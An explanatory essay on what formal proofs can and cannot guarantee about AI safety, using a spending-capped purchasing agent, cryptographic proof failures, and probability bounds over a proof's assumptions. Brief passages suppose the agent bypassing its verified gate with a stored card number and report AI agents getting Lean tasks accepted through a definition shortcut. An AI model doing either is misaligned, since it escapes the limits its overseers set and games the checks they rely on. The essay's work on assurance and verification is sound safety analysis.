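# Formal proofs as evidence that AI systems are safe, and the assumptions that limit them

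## What a formal proof about an AI system says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system has a stated property. Engineers have used it on processor chips, operating systems and cryptographic software, and some researchers hope to use it on AI systems, which can meet far more situations than anyone could test. A successful proof shows that a mathematical description of the system has the property. Applying that result to the real system requires assumptions that the proof does not establish.

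### Proofs, tests and models

A formal proof is a derivation in a fixed logic, written out so fully that a machine can check every step. People write such proofs with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that keeps track of the definitions and fills in routine steps. One small part of the program, the kernel, decides whether to accept a proof. Mistakes in the rest of the software do no harm as long as the kernel rejects any faulty proof that results. A checker is sound if it accepts no proof of a false statement.

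The theorem relates a specification, which is the formal statement of the property the designers want, to a system model, which is a mathematical description of the program, network or machine. Often it also includes a world model, which describes the environment in which the system acts. A typical theorem is that every behaviour of the system model satisfies the specification in every situation the world model allows.

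Testing shows how a system behaves only on the inputs that were tried. A single 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A proof can cover every value because its argument holds for an arbitrary input.

In *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance*, Russinoff (1999) wrote out the square-root instruction of AMD's K5 processor as a program in a formal language and proved that its results meet the IEEE standard for computer arithmetic. The prover ACL2 checked a version of the theorem. The analysis led to a change in the chip's microcode, the low-level program that carries out the instruction. However, the proof was about the formal program, which Russinoff had based on the microcode and the design of the arithmetic unit, so it could not rule out errors caused by a flaw in the silicon.

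What a user can conclude from a proof therefore has a conditional form:

*If assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold, then the system has property P.*

An assumption here is anything that the proof does not establish but that must be true for the theorem to apply to the real system. The essay *Proofs, Implications, and Models* compares logic to adding equal weights to both sides of a scale. This keeps a balanced scale balanced, but it does not show that the scale was balanced to begin with. If one of the assumptions is false, the theorem implies nothing about whether the real system has property P. If the system violates P, at least one assumption must be false, so an investigator can look for the cause by checking the assumptions.

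A formal proof states some of its assumptions as hypotheses of the theorem, but it also depends on assumptions it does not state. For example, a proof cannot establish that its definitions match what the designers had in mind, and a proof that the proof checker is sound would need its own checker. Engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the software, hardware and definitions that must be right for a verified claim to hold.

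Public accounts of a proof sometimes leave out the assumptions it depends on. Schneier on Security's *Proving a Computer Program's Correctness* quotes a news report on seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program of a computer, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). An average of six people had worked for more than five years to verify about 7,500 lines of code, and the report described the result as "100 per cent bug-free" and immune to crashes. That description omits both the specification the team had proved the code meets and the assumptions the proof made about the machinery around the code.

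### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its supplies. The agent runs on a large neural network, and nobody tries to prove anything about the network. The engineers write a small program, the gate, that sits between the agent and the company's bank. Whenever the agent requests a payment, the gate gets the payment's total cost in dollars, including fees, from the bank. It allows the payment only if adding that amount would keep the day's running total at or below $1,000.

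The engineers then prove that the agent never spends more than $1,000 a day. They write *s* for the running total and *r* for the cost of the next payment, a positive number. Each day begins with *s* = 0. If *s* is at most 1,000 before a request, it is at most 1,000 afterwards, because the gate either refuses the payment, which leaves *s* unchanged, or approves it, which it does only when *s* + *r* ≤ 1,000. By induction, the total stays within the limit after any number of requests in any order. The proof holds even if the agent is malfunctioning or under a hacker's control, because no step depends on why the agent makes a request.

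Researchers call this kind of component a shield. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, built shields to keep simulated self-driving cars from hitting other road users. For one set of experiments, in a parking lot, Cano Córdoba computed the shield from models of the car and the pedestrian, so the protection it gives depends on how accurate those models are.

The purchasing agent's guarantee depends on four links.

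| Link | Assumption | How the agent could overspend if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | The proof checker is sound | The kernel accepted a faulty proof, and some sequence of requests gets past the limit |
| Statement | The formal definition of "spend" is the one the company means, subscriptions included | Renewals of old subscriptions leave the account without entering the day's total |
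| Machine | Every payment passes through the verified gate | The agent finds a stored card number and pays a shop directly |
| Environment | The bank reports amounts correctly | The bank quotes one price and charges a higher one |

The evidence for these assumptions comes from different sources. Logicians and programmers can examine the checker for bugs, which kernels have had before. Only the company knows what it means by "spending". Evidence about the bank comes from contracts and past statements, and further work on the proof would not add to it. The proof also doesn't provide the probabilities needed to judge how much each doubt should lower a buyer's confidence.

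### Provable security in cryptography

Cryptographers have worked with theorems of this kind for decades, and their experience shows that a system can be broken even when the theorems about it are true. *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) proposed the first public-key encryption scheme with a security proof. The user, Alice, multiplies two large secret primes *p* and *q* and publishes the product *n*. *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2004) describes a simplified version in which a sender squares the message, divides by *n* and transmits the remainder. Alice knows the primes, so she can take square roots and recover the message.

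Rabin proved that any program that extracts square roots modulo *n*, a product of two primes, can be used to find those primes. The method is to choose a random number *x*, square it modulo *n*, and give the program the result. The square has four roots, and the input is the same whichever of them was *x*. Half the time, therefore, the program returns a root *m* that is neither *x* nor −*x*, and the greatest common divisor of *m* − *x* and *n* is one of the primes. With *n* = 77 and *x* = 10, the square leaves remainder 23, whose roots are 10, 67, 32 and 45. (Here 67 is the same as −10.) If the program returns 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. After *k* attempts the chance of failure is 1 in 2ᵏ. Rabin showed that even a program that works in one case in a thousand is enough to factor *n* in about 2,000 times as long as one run of the program.

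This argument reduces breaking the cipher to factoring, but it does not prove that factoring is hard. Rabin claimed security only as long as factoring large numbers remains practically intractable. Koblitz and Menezes (2010) point out in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography* that an unconditional security proof for a public-key system would also prove P ≠ NP, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The evidence that factoring is hard is that many capable people have looked for a fast method without finding one. Dai (2005) wrote in a mailing-list post, *mathematical reasoning*, that cryptographers rely heavily on informal reasoning because they cannot prove their ciphers hard to break.

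Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the rival RSA cipher, noticed that an attacker could break Rabin's scheme without a faster way to factor, by using Alice herself as the root-extracting program. The attacker picks *x*, squares it, and sends Alice the result as though it were an ordinary encrypted message. If the attacker can trick her into revealing the decryption, the calculation in Rabin's proof yields the primes half the time. Ten such decryptions give a 99.9 per cent chance of finding the primes, and the attacker can then read everything people send her. Koblitz and Menezes stress the irony that the feature behind the proof also exposed the scheme to this kind of attack, known as a chosen-ciphertext attack.

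Rabin's theorem remained true after Rivest's observation, because its definition of an attack covered someone working from the public key and the ciphertext but not someone who gets help from Alice. Rabin had thought of a similar attack on signatures and recommended that signers add a random suffix to each message, partly to block it, but plain encryption had no such protection. A proof about the purchasing agent has the same kind of gap if its definition of "spend" omits subscriptions, since the agent can then use up the money on subscriptions while the proof remains valid.

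A later case did involve an error in a proof. In *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing*, Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues (2007) designed a scheme in which several internet routers sign in turn to produce one short signature. They showed that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a new mathematical problem, and they offered a proof that this problem is hard, at least for an attacker who uses only the basic operations of the underlying group. Such an attacker would supposedly need around √*p* steps, where *p* is the size of the group. For a typical *p* of about 2¹⁶⁰, that is 2⁸⁰ steps.

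Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009), in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, needed two queries and some school algebra. The problem allows a solver to request valid answers for numbers such as *m*₁ and *m*₂, and then demands a valid answer for a new number *m*′. Every valid answer contains a secret quantity that the solver cannot compute. Hwang and colleagues chose two weights that satisfy

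β₁ + β₂ = 1 and β₁/*m*₁ + β₂/*m*₂ = 1/*m*′.

When the solver combines the two known answers with these weights, suitably scaled, the result contains the secret quantity exactly once, as a valid answer for *m*′ requires. The solver doesn't need to learn the secret quantity to do this. Nearly the same calculation forges a signature on any message.

So the link from forgery to the mathematical problem was correct, but the theorem about the problem's hardness was false. Koblitz and Menezes found that its four-page proof treats the attacker as someone who makes queries and waits for two group elements to coincide. It overlooks that an attacker can also do arithmetic with the exponents and solve one or two equations. Boldyreva and colleagues withdrew the scheme and published a replacement with a new assumption and a revised proof.

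A proof assistant would have caught the mistake if it had been given a correct definition of what an attacker may do, because the theorem was false and a sound kernel would have accepted no proof of it. But the same oversight could have gone into the definition, and the kernel would then have accepted a proof of a true theorem about an unrealistically weak attacker.

The system model can also be wrong. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, recount how the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell proved in 2009 that a Bluetooth procedure for agreeing on a secret key was secure. In Lindell's model, the two devices confirm the whole of each value they exchange, but in real Bluetooth those values are points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and the devices confirmed only the first coordinate. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann altered the second coordinate in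 transit, and a quarter of the time both devices agreed on a key of zero, which the attacker also knew.

Despite their criticism, Koblitz and Menezes do not want cryptographers to give up proofs. Writing a proof requires precision, and the finished proof rules out some categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others and on the proof's assumptions.

### MIRI's position and Yudkowsky's remark

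The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, took a similar view in October 2013. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* uses Rabin's scheme and the broken signature as examples, although it wrongly names the ordered multisignature as the scheme that failed, when it was the other of the two that Boldyreva and colleagues had proposed. The paper extends the argument from ciphers to "friendly" AI, meaning a highly capable AI whose behaviour is good for people. Nobody can be completely certain that a formal specification of friendliness captures everything that matters, or that a complex proof is free of errors. MIRI expected the specification to be the harder part because it involves much philosophy. Proofs would complement testing and give developers more confidence than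 they could otherwise have, though perhaps only in the top control layer of a system.

MIRI summed up its message with the slogan "If we prove it correct, it might work," and added that without a proof the system definitely will not work. The second claim is much stronger, and MIRI's essay gives little support for it. RSA, for example, went into wide use without a proof that breaking it is as hard as factoring. A cipher is far simpler than a general AI, so the example doesn't refute this claim, but it suggests that the claim needs a separate argument.

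A MIRI note reproduces a September 2005 mailing-list remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, about machine-checked proofs of processor designs. He hoped that a future AI could use similar proofs when it rewrites its own code. He considered it important that, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure." He did not claim that proof brings certainty, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

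This is largely right about derivations, and it is a difference from informal argument. Suppose that each step of an informal argument has a 99.99 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that every step is correct is then 99.9 per cent for ten steps, but 37 per cent for ten thousand. In a formal proof, every step passes the same check against the same few rules, so doubt about the rules counts only once, however long the proof is.

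Consistency is generally weaker than soundness, because a consistent set of axioms can still imply something false. For a claim like the purchasing agent's, though, consistency is enough. If the claim about the gate were false, some finite series of requests would take the total past $1,000. Any reasonable logic can verify a finite calculation, so the axioms would prove both that the limit holds and that it fails, which would make them inconsistent. However, a longer proof exercises more of the checker's code, so it is more likely to trigger a bug.

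Yudkowsky's remark applies only to the derivation. It doesn't address whether the definition of "spend" is right, whether the agent can pay by another route, or whether the bank's figures are accurate. Length matters for these assumptions, although it doesn't matter inside the proof. Theorems about large systems tend to need long specifications and detailed models, and each definition could contain a mistake that no kernel will detect.

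## How a proof changes the probability that a system will fail

The maker of the purchasing agent can tell a buyer that the proof checker accepted the proof, but the buyer wants to know how likely the agent is to overspend. To get from the checker's result to an answer, the buyer has to infer first that the theorem is true, and then from the theorem that the real system will keep to its limit. A bug in the checker's kernel would undermine the first inference, and a stored card number would undermine the second.

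### From an accepted proof to a true theorem

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. For a proof checker the rule is

odds after acceptance = odds before × P(accepted | true) / P(accepted | false).

Here P(accepted | true) is the probability that the checker accepts a proof of the theorem if the theorem is true. We can derive the rule by writing P(true | accepted) as P(accepted | true) × P(true) / P(accepted), doing the same for "false", and dividing the first expression by the second, which cancels P(accepted).

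Suppose the engineers start out thinking that their claim about the gate is as likely to be true as false, which means odds of 1 to 1. If it is true, they have a 50 per cent chance of finishing a proof that the checker accepts. If it is false, there is one chance in two million that a bug lets a faulty proof through. The ratio is then 0.5 / 0.0000005, or one million, so acceptance raises the odds to a million to one and leaves a chance of about 10⁻⁶ that the theorem is false. (These inputs are invented.)

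The starting odds still matter. If the engineers had given the claim only a 1 per cent chance of being true, the same acceptance would have brought the odds to about 10,000 to 1, so a surprising theorem deserves more suspicion than an unsurprising one. The probability that a true claim gets an accepted proof matters much less, since raising it from 50 per cent to certainty only doubles the resulting odds. An accepted proof is strong evidence almost entirely because a false claim is so unlikely to get one. That probability depends on the checker and on how people or programs produced the proof, and it rises when a program searches through many candidate proofs for one that passes. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) illustrates this with an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted.

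In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) proves the same rule for any process that filters answers through an imperfect check. He also shows that the ratios of several checks multiply if their errors are independent both when the answer is right and when it is wrong. A second checker with a ratio of 1,000 would then raise the engineers' odds of a million to one to a billion to one. If both checkers contain the same mistaken rule, the second acceptance raises the odds far less.

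Even a perfect checker settles only the first inference. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. This could happen without any error in the kernel, because a badly written definition can make a formal statement easy to prove.

### From a true theorem to a safe system

Let F be the event that the system fails, and let A mean that every assumption holds. Any failure happens either when A is true or when A is false, and never both, so

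P(F) = P(F and A) + P(F and not A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(F and A) equals P(F | A) × P(A), and the same goes for the other term. This gives the law of total probability:

P(F) = P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A).

The proof limits one factor, P(F | A). If the theorem rules out failure altogether, that factor is zero. Other theorems only cap the probability of failure, for instance because the world model includes random events. If the proved bound is *p*, then P(F | A) ≤ *p*.

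A buyer will rarely have a direct estimate of P(not A), but may have a separate estimate for each assumption A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. The chance that at least one of them is false is at most the sum of the chances that each is false. Since P(A) is at most 1,

P(F) ≤ *p* + P(F | not A) × [P(not A₁) + P(not A₂) + … + P(not Aₙ)].

The sum is never too low, even if the assumptions depend on one another. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and the first assumption is false in 100 and the second is false in 100. Then at most 200 futures contain a false assumption. If the two groups overlap, the sum is too high because it counts some futures twice.

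Multiplying the chances that each assumption holds instead gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent for both, and so a 19 per cent chance that at least one is false. That is right only if the assumptions are independent. If they are never both false, the true figure is 20 per cent and multiplying understates the danger; if they are always false together, it is 10 per cent. The correct formula for the chance that both hold multiplies P(A₁) by P(A₂ | A₁), the chance that the second assumption holds given that the first does, but a buyer seldom knows that second number.

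The same bound is a theorem in logic about valid arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits it to Patrick Suppes, who showed in 1966 that the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities reaches the bound, so no formula that uses only the premises' individual uncertainties can give a tighter one.

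Ernest Adams later found a tighter bound for arguments with redundant premises. If either of two premises is enough to support the conclusion, each one's doubt is halved, because the conclusion can be false only if both premises are. Suppose the gate got each price from two sources and used the higher one. The limit would then hold as long as at least one source's price was not too low, so doubts of 5 and 3 per cent about the sources would add 4 percentage points to the total instead of 8.

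The chance that at least one assumption is false cannot be lower than the chance that the most doubtful one is false, however much work goes into the others.

### The purchasing agent's risk

Let F be the event that the agent spends more than $1,000 on at least one day in its first year. Suppose the buyer would put the chance of F at 20 per cent if nobody had verified the gate. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent never overspends, so *p* is zero. If an assumption is false, the buyer returns to the estimate of 20 per cent. All the inputs below are illustrative.

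| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Contribution to the risk of overspending (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
| The definition of "spend" is the intended one | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Every payment passes through the gate | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| The bank reports amounts correctly | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.061001 | 1.22 |

The proof lowers the risk from 20 per cent to at most about 1.2 per cent. A perfect checker would lower this bound by only 0.00002 percentage points, and a checker a thousand times worse than the current one would raise it only to 1.24 per cent. If the company compared a sample of quotes with the actual charges and this cut its doubt about the bank from 5 to 1 per cent, the bound would fall to 0.42 per cent.

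If the four assumptions were independent, the chance that at least one is false would be 6.04 per cent, which is one minus the product of their probabilities of being true. Adding their probabilities of being false gives 6.10 per cent. The sum is slightly higher because it counts cases where several assumptions are false more than once, and such cases are rare when each probability is small. The gap grows when there are many assumptions or when each is more likely to be false.

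A single figure of 20 per cent for all four cases is crude, since some false assumptions do more harm than others. The buyer can replace it with a separate figure for each:

P(F) ≤ *p* + P(F | not A₁) × P(not A₁) + … + P(F | not Aₙ) × P(not Aₙ).

A wrong quote from the bank might matter only on days when spending is already close to the limit, and so lead to overspending 10 per cent of the time. A flawed definition might lead to overspending half the time, an unguarded payment route 90 per cent of the time, and an unsound checker always. The total hardly changes, at 1.09 per cent, but a flawed definition now contributes as much to it as a wrong quote does. These figures are for one year, and they would need to be calculated more carefully if small errors built up with every payment.

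The same arithmetic limits what a better theorem can achieve. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim, accepted with 99 per cent confidence, that a system's chance of failing on each use is at most 10⁻⁹. If the claim is wrong, they suppose, the chance could be as high as 10⁻³. The worst-case risk is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

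about ten thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the engineers went back and proved a bound of 10⁻¹² with the same 99 per cent confidence, the risk in early use would still be about 10⁻⁵.

### When the doubt is larger than the risk

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this argument about scientific reports on possible catastrophes. Suppose a report argues that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, a figure that assumes its argument is sound. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

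One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical study of the medical literature which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, although some retractions are for misconduct rather than error.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in an argument into three kinds: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model, and a wrong calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 had a good theory but an inadequate model. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. For the purchasing agent, a proof assistant removes most of the doubt about the calculation.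 The doubts about the definition, the gate and the bank are closer to doubts about the model.

Ord and colleagues take their main cases from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create a particle of "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of this below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a 10⁻⁴ chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported.

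The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived billions of years of natural collisions. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if such planets were rare. They corrected for this and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² per year. Checking the 30 steps by machine would probably not have exposed the flaw, because it lay in the assumption that the Earth's survival was evidence of safety.

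Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely this would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, the chance of disaster must be below 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has only a 10⁻⁴ chance of being flawed, which they thought generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They knew of no substantial argument that it was that low. They stressed that the figures were illustrative, and concluded that the latest safety report should not settle the question.

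They praised how the collider's defenders had built their case and did not say that the collider was dangerous. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argue in their report that any black holes would decay at once. If that is wrong, they argue that the black holes would be unlikely to lose their electric charge. If that is wrong too, they argue that dense stars would not have survived the same process in nature if the black holes were dangerous. A second argument helps to the extent that it could still be right if the first is wrong.

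Scott Alexander's essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point by distinguishing confidence inside an argument from confidence outside it. In its example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, which is the confidence inside the argument. Confidence outside the argument must also allow for a bug in the program or a staff member having swapped the candidates' names, and each of these is more likely than one in a billion.

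Alexander argues that a broken model gives no reason to move away from what one thought before, which in his example was 50 per cent, so a flaw is not as likely to mean that the model's figure is too low as that it is too high. Doubt about an argument doesn't raise the one-in-a-billion chance that a given person wins a fair lottery with a billion players, because that figure was the starting point and no argument was needed to reach it.

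From this he derives the rule that an argument we trust at 99 per cent can lower the probability of a disaster by a factor of at most 100, however low the probability calculated in the argument. The rule follows from the second term of the law of total probability, if we would return to our earlier estimate on learning that the argument is flawed. It also applies to the purchasing agent, whose doubts add up to 6.1 per cent. The proof therefore cuts the agent's estimate of the risk by a factor of about 16 (1 / 0.061), from 20 per cent to 1.22 per cent.

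Alexander treats a mathematical theorem as the limiting case. The proof itself gives 100 per cent confidence, so the only remaining doubt is whether someone made a mistake. Gwern, in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, similarly applies Ord and colleagues' paper and concludes that the unreliability of published proofs limits how confident anyone should be in any belief. That limit is serious for informal proofs. A machine-checked proof is much less likely to contain a mistake, so the limit on confidence then comes from the assumptions outside the proof.

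A flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger, as a commenter called Randall pointed out under Schneier's post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009). In his example, a paper argues that a pink unicorn will not impale him. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, his chance of being impaled is still not one in 10,000. The strange-matter case supports his point, since the estimated risk was still tiny after the flaw was corrected. The formula already allows for this through the factor P(F | not A), which is practically zero for the unicorn. A buyer has good reason to keep that factor well above zero for an unverified program that spends money, because such programs do go wrong.

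### Where the probabilities come from

A more troublesome objection in the same comment thread is that nobody knows P(not A) or P(F | not A), so the formula turns guesses into an official-looking number. Many safety engineers share this worry. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical methods for expressing confidence negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone can reduce mixed evidence to a single figure.

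One reply is to ask experts for less. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, ask only for a claim and a doubt: the expert believes, with probability 1 − *x*, that the system's chance of failing on each use is below *y*. They then assume the worst that is consistent with this. If the claim is true, the chance of failure is *y*, and if it is false, the system is certain to fail. The chance of failure on a randomly chosen use is therefore at most

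(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

Under this bound, an expert who supports a requirement of one failure in 1,000 uses by claiming one in 10,000 needs 99.91 per cent confidence in the claim. A requirement of one in 100,000 needs more than 99.999 per cent, which the three authors doubt any real expert would claim to have. For the purchasing agent, assuming the same worst case sets P(F | not A) to 1 and raises the bound from 1.2 to 6.1 per cent. That is still less than a third of the original 20 per cent, and it no longer depends on a guess about what happens when an assumption is false.

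Small doubts can also dominate estimates that people make without a formula. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a nuclear safety system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than one use in 100, but their answers implied an average failure rate of one in 100, because they placed the remaining 10 per cent of their belief on much higher rates.

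Another reply is sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time and observing how the result changes. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) includes an example in which confidence in the main claim falls as belief in one assumption goes from complete acceptance to complete rejection. For the purchasing agent, if every doubt in the table is too low by a factor of three, the bound rises to 3.7 per cent, but the bank remains the largest source of risk. The doubt about the checker would have to be 50,000 times larger to matter as much as the bank. The advice to check the bank before improving the checker therefore holds even if the guesses contain large errors.

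The decision to buy may be more sensitive to the estimate of P(F | not A). A company that can tolerate a 5 per cent risk needs P(F | not A) to be below 82 per cent, and may feel sure that it is. A company that can tolerate only 1 per cent needs it to be below about 16 per cent. If that company guesses 20 per cent, the agent's risk is slightly too high, and the company should look for evidence about P(F | not A) before relying on that result.

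*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* attributes a similar position to Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed one of the leading numerical methods. On this view, the probabilities are useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more work would help, but their absolute values mean little. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby assess an argument's logic separately from its probability. This is sensible, because an invalid argument doesn't support its conclusion, however high the probability assigned to it.

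Their method also requires an explicit claim that the engineers have identified all the hazards. The sum covers only the listed assumptions, so it needs a similar claim. Rabin's encryption scheme fell to an attack that its security definition left out, and a doubt that nobody had listed would have added nothing to the total. The buyer can add a fifth assumption, that the list is complete, and estimate the doubt about it. A doubt of 3 per cent would raise the bound on the agent's risk from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent. This doubt is the hardest to estimate, and past experience with similar systems is probably the best guide.

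### Whether a theorem can have a probability

Using Bayes' rule for the first inference raises a theoretical difficulty. The standard axioms of probability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them, give probability 1 to every logical truth and to anything that follows from premises with probability 1. So a reasoner who obeys the axioms and is certain of the basic principles of arithmetic must already be certain of every theorem that follows from them. Such a reasoner could learn nothing about a true theorem from the checker's acceptance, and P(accepted | false) would be undefined, because it is conditional on something impossible.

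The difficulty is real for an ideal reasoner with unlimited time, but people and computers have limited time. Whether 1,000,003 is prime is a matter of pure arithmetic, yet someone who has not done the calculation might reasonably base a bet on the fact that about one in seven odd numbers near a million is prime. After a few minutes of trial division, the bettor learns that 1,000,003 is prime and changes the odds. The engineers likewise change their odds after they run the checker.

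Whether the code of a checker's kernel, run as intended, accepts a faulty proof is also a mathematical question, so attributing the doubt to the checker's software doesn't help. An ideal reasoner would know the answer from reading the code and would be uncertain only about hardware faults.

Philosophers and computer scientists call this kind of doubt logical uncertainty. Work on assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences goes back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes that the resulting probabilities describe what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever. They are little help to someone who has to decide before the calculation is finished.

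*Logical Induction* (2016), from MIRI, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every sentence in a formal language and revises them day by day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the earlier paper's standard of rationality through a stock market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 50 per cent will buy or sell its share for 50 cents.

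The reasoner meets the standard if, roughly, no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices. A reasoner who kept giving high prices to an easily recognisable class of false sentences would fail, because a simple trader could repeatedly sell those shares. A reasoner who meets the standard learns to predict many patterns of mathematical truth long before proofs of the individual cases arrive. For sentences whose truth looks random, such as claims about distant digits of a number, the reasoner learns to use the overall frequency, as the bettor did with primes.

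This answers the objection in principle, because it gives a precise sense in which a limited reasoner can be uncertain about mathematics and still be rational. But it does not supply the engineers' numbers, because the standard restricts how the prices behave in the long run and permits almost any price for a particular theorem on a given day. A figure such as one in two million for P(accepted | false) has to come from the checkers' track record.

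## When the checker accepts a false proof

Proof checkers have made few known mistakes, but few people had tried hard to fool them until 2026, when AI models changed that within a few months.

### Published proofs and checked proofs

Nobody has measured how often published proofs are wrong. Gwern gathered the available evidence and found mostly anecdotes. Ralph Boas, an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results he saw were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Before publishing David Hilbert's collected papers, his editors hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the errors, which took her three years. She repaired every paper except a late attempt on the continuum hypothesis, and the theorems hardly changed.

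Wrong proofs seem to be much more common than false theorems, perhaps because good mathematicians can often tell what is true before they can prove it. Programmers have a worse record, since they usually believe a program works when they release it, and it usually has bugs. So if a proof about a program is wrong, there is less reason to expect the claim to be true anyway.

Machine-checked proofs do far better. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports that con-leche, a new checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability, checks the whole library in about 100 seconds. If none of 300,000 randomly chosen items has a fault, the true fault rate is below about 1 in 100,000, with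 95 per cent confidence. This is only a rough guide for Mathlib, because its theorems build on one another and so are not a random sample. It is also of little use for judging proofs designed to deceive the checker.

Three recent retractions are weak evidence that mathematics papers with Lean code are more reliable than those without it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 per cent of which include some Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. If three of the 722 papers were retracted at random, the chance that none had Lean code would be about one in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). If the three share a single mistake, they count as one case, and the chance is 55 per cent.

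### How a kernel confines trust

There are two main ways to make sure that a proof assistant's kernel checks every proof.

Lean and Rocq record each proof as a proof object. In their logic, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A proof that A implies B is a function *f* that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel accepts *f*(*a*) as a proof of B if *a* is a proof of A, and rejects it if *a* proves something unrelated. Because the object is a complete record of the proof, a user can save it to a file and check it with another checker written by other people in another programming language.

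Half a century ago, Robin Milner found a way to do without this record. Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, explains that Milner designed the programming language ML for this purpose. In systems of this kind, such as Isabelle and HOL Light, "theorem" is an abstract type. Any part of the program can store a theorem or pass it on, but only the kernel's functions can make one. One of these functions takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The ML compiler rejects any other code that tries to make a theorem another way. Because the kernel checks each step as it happens, the system can then discard the step, which saves a lot of memory. But unless the system keeps a log, a second checker has nothing to examine.

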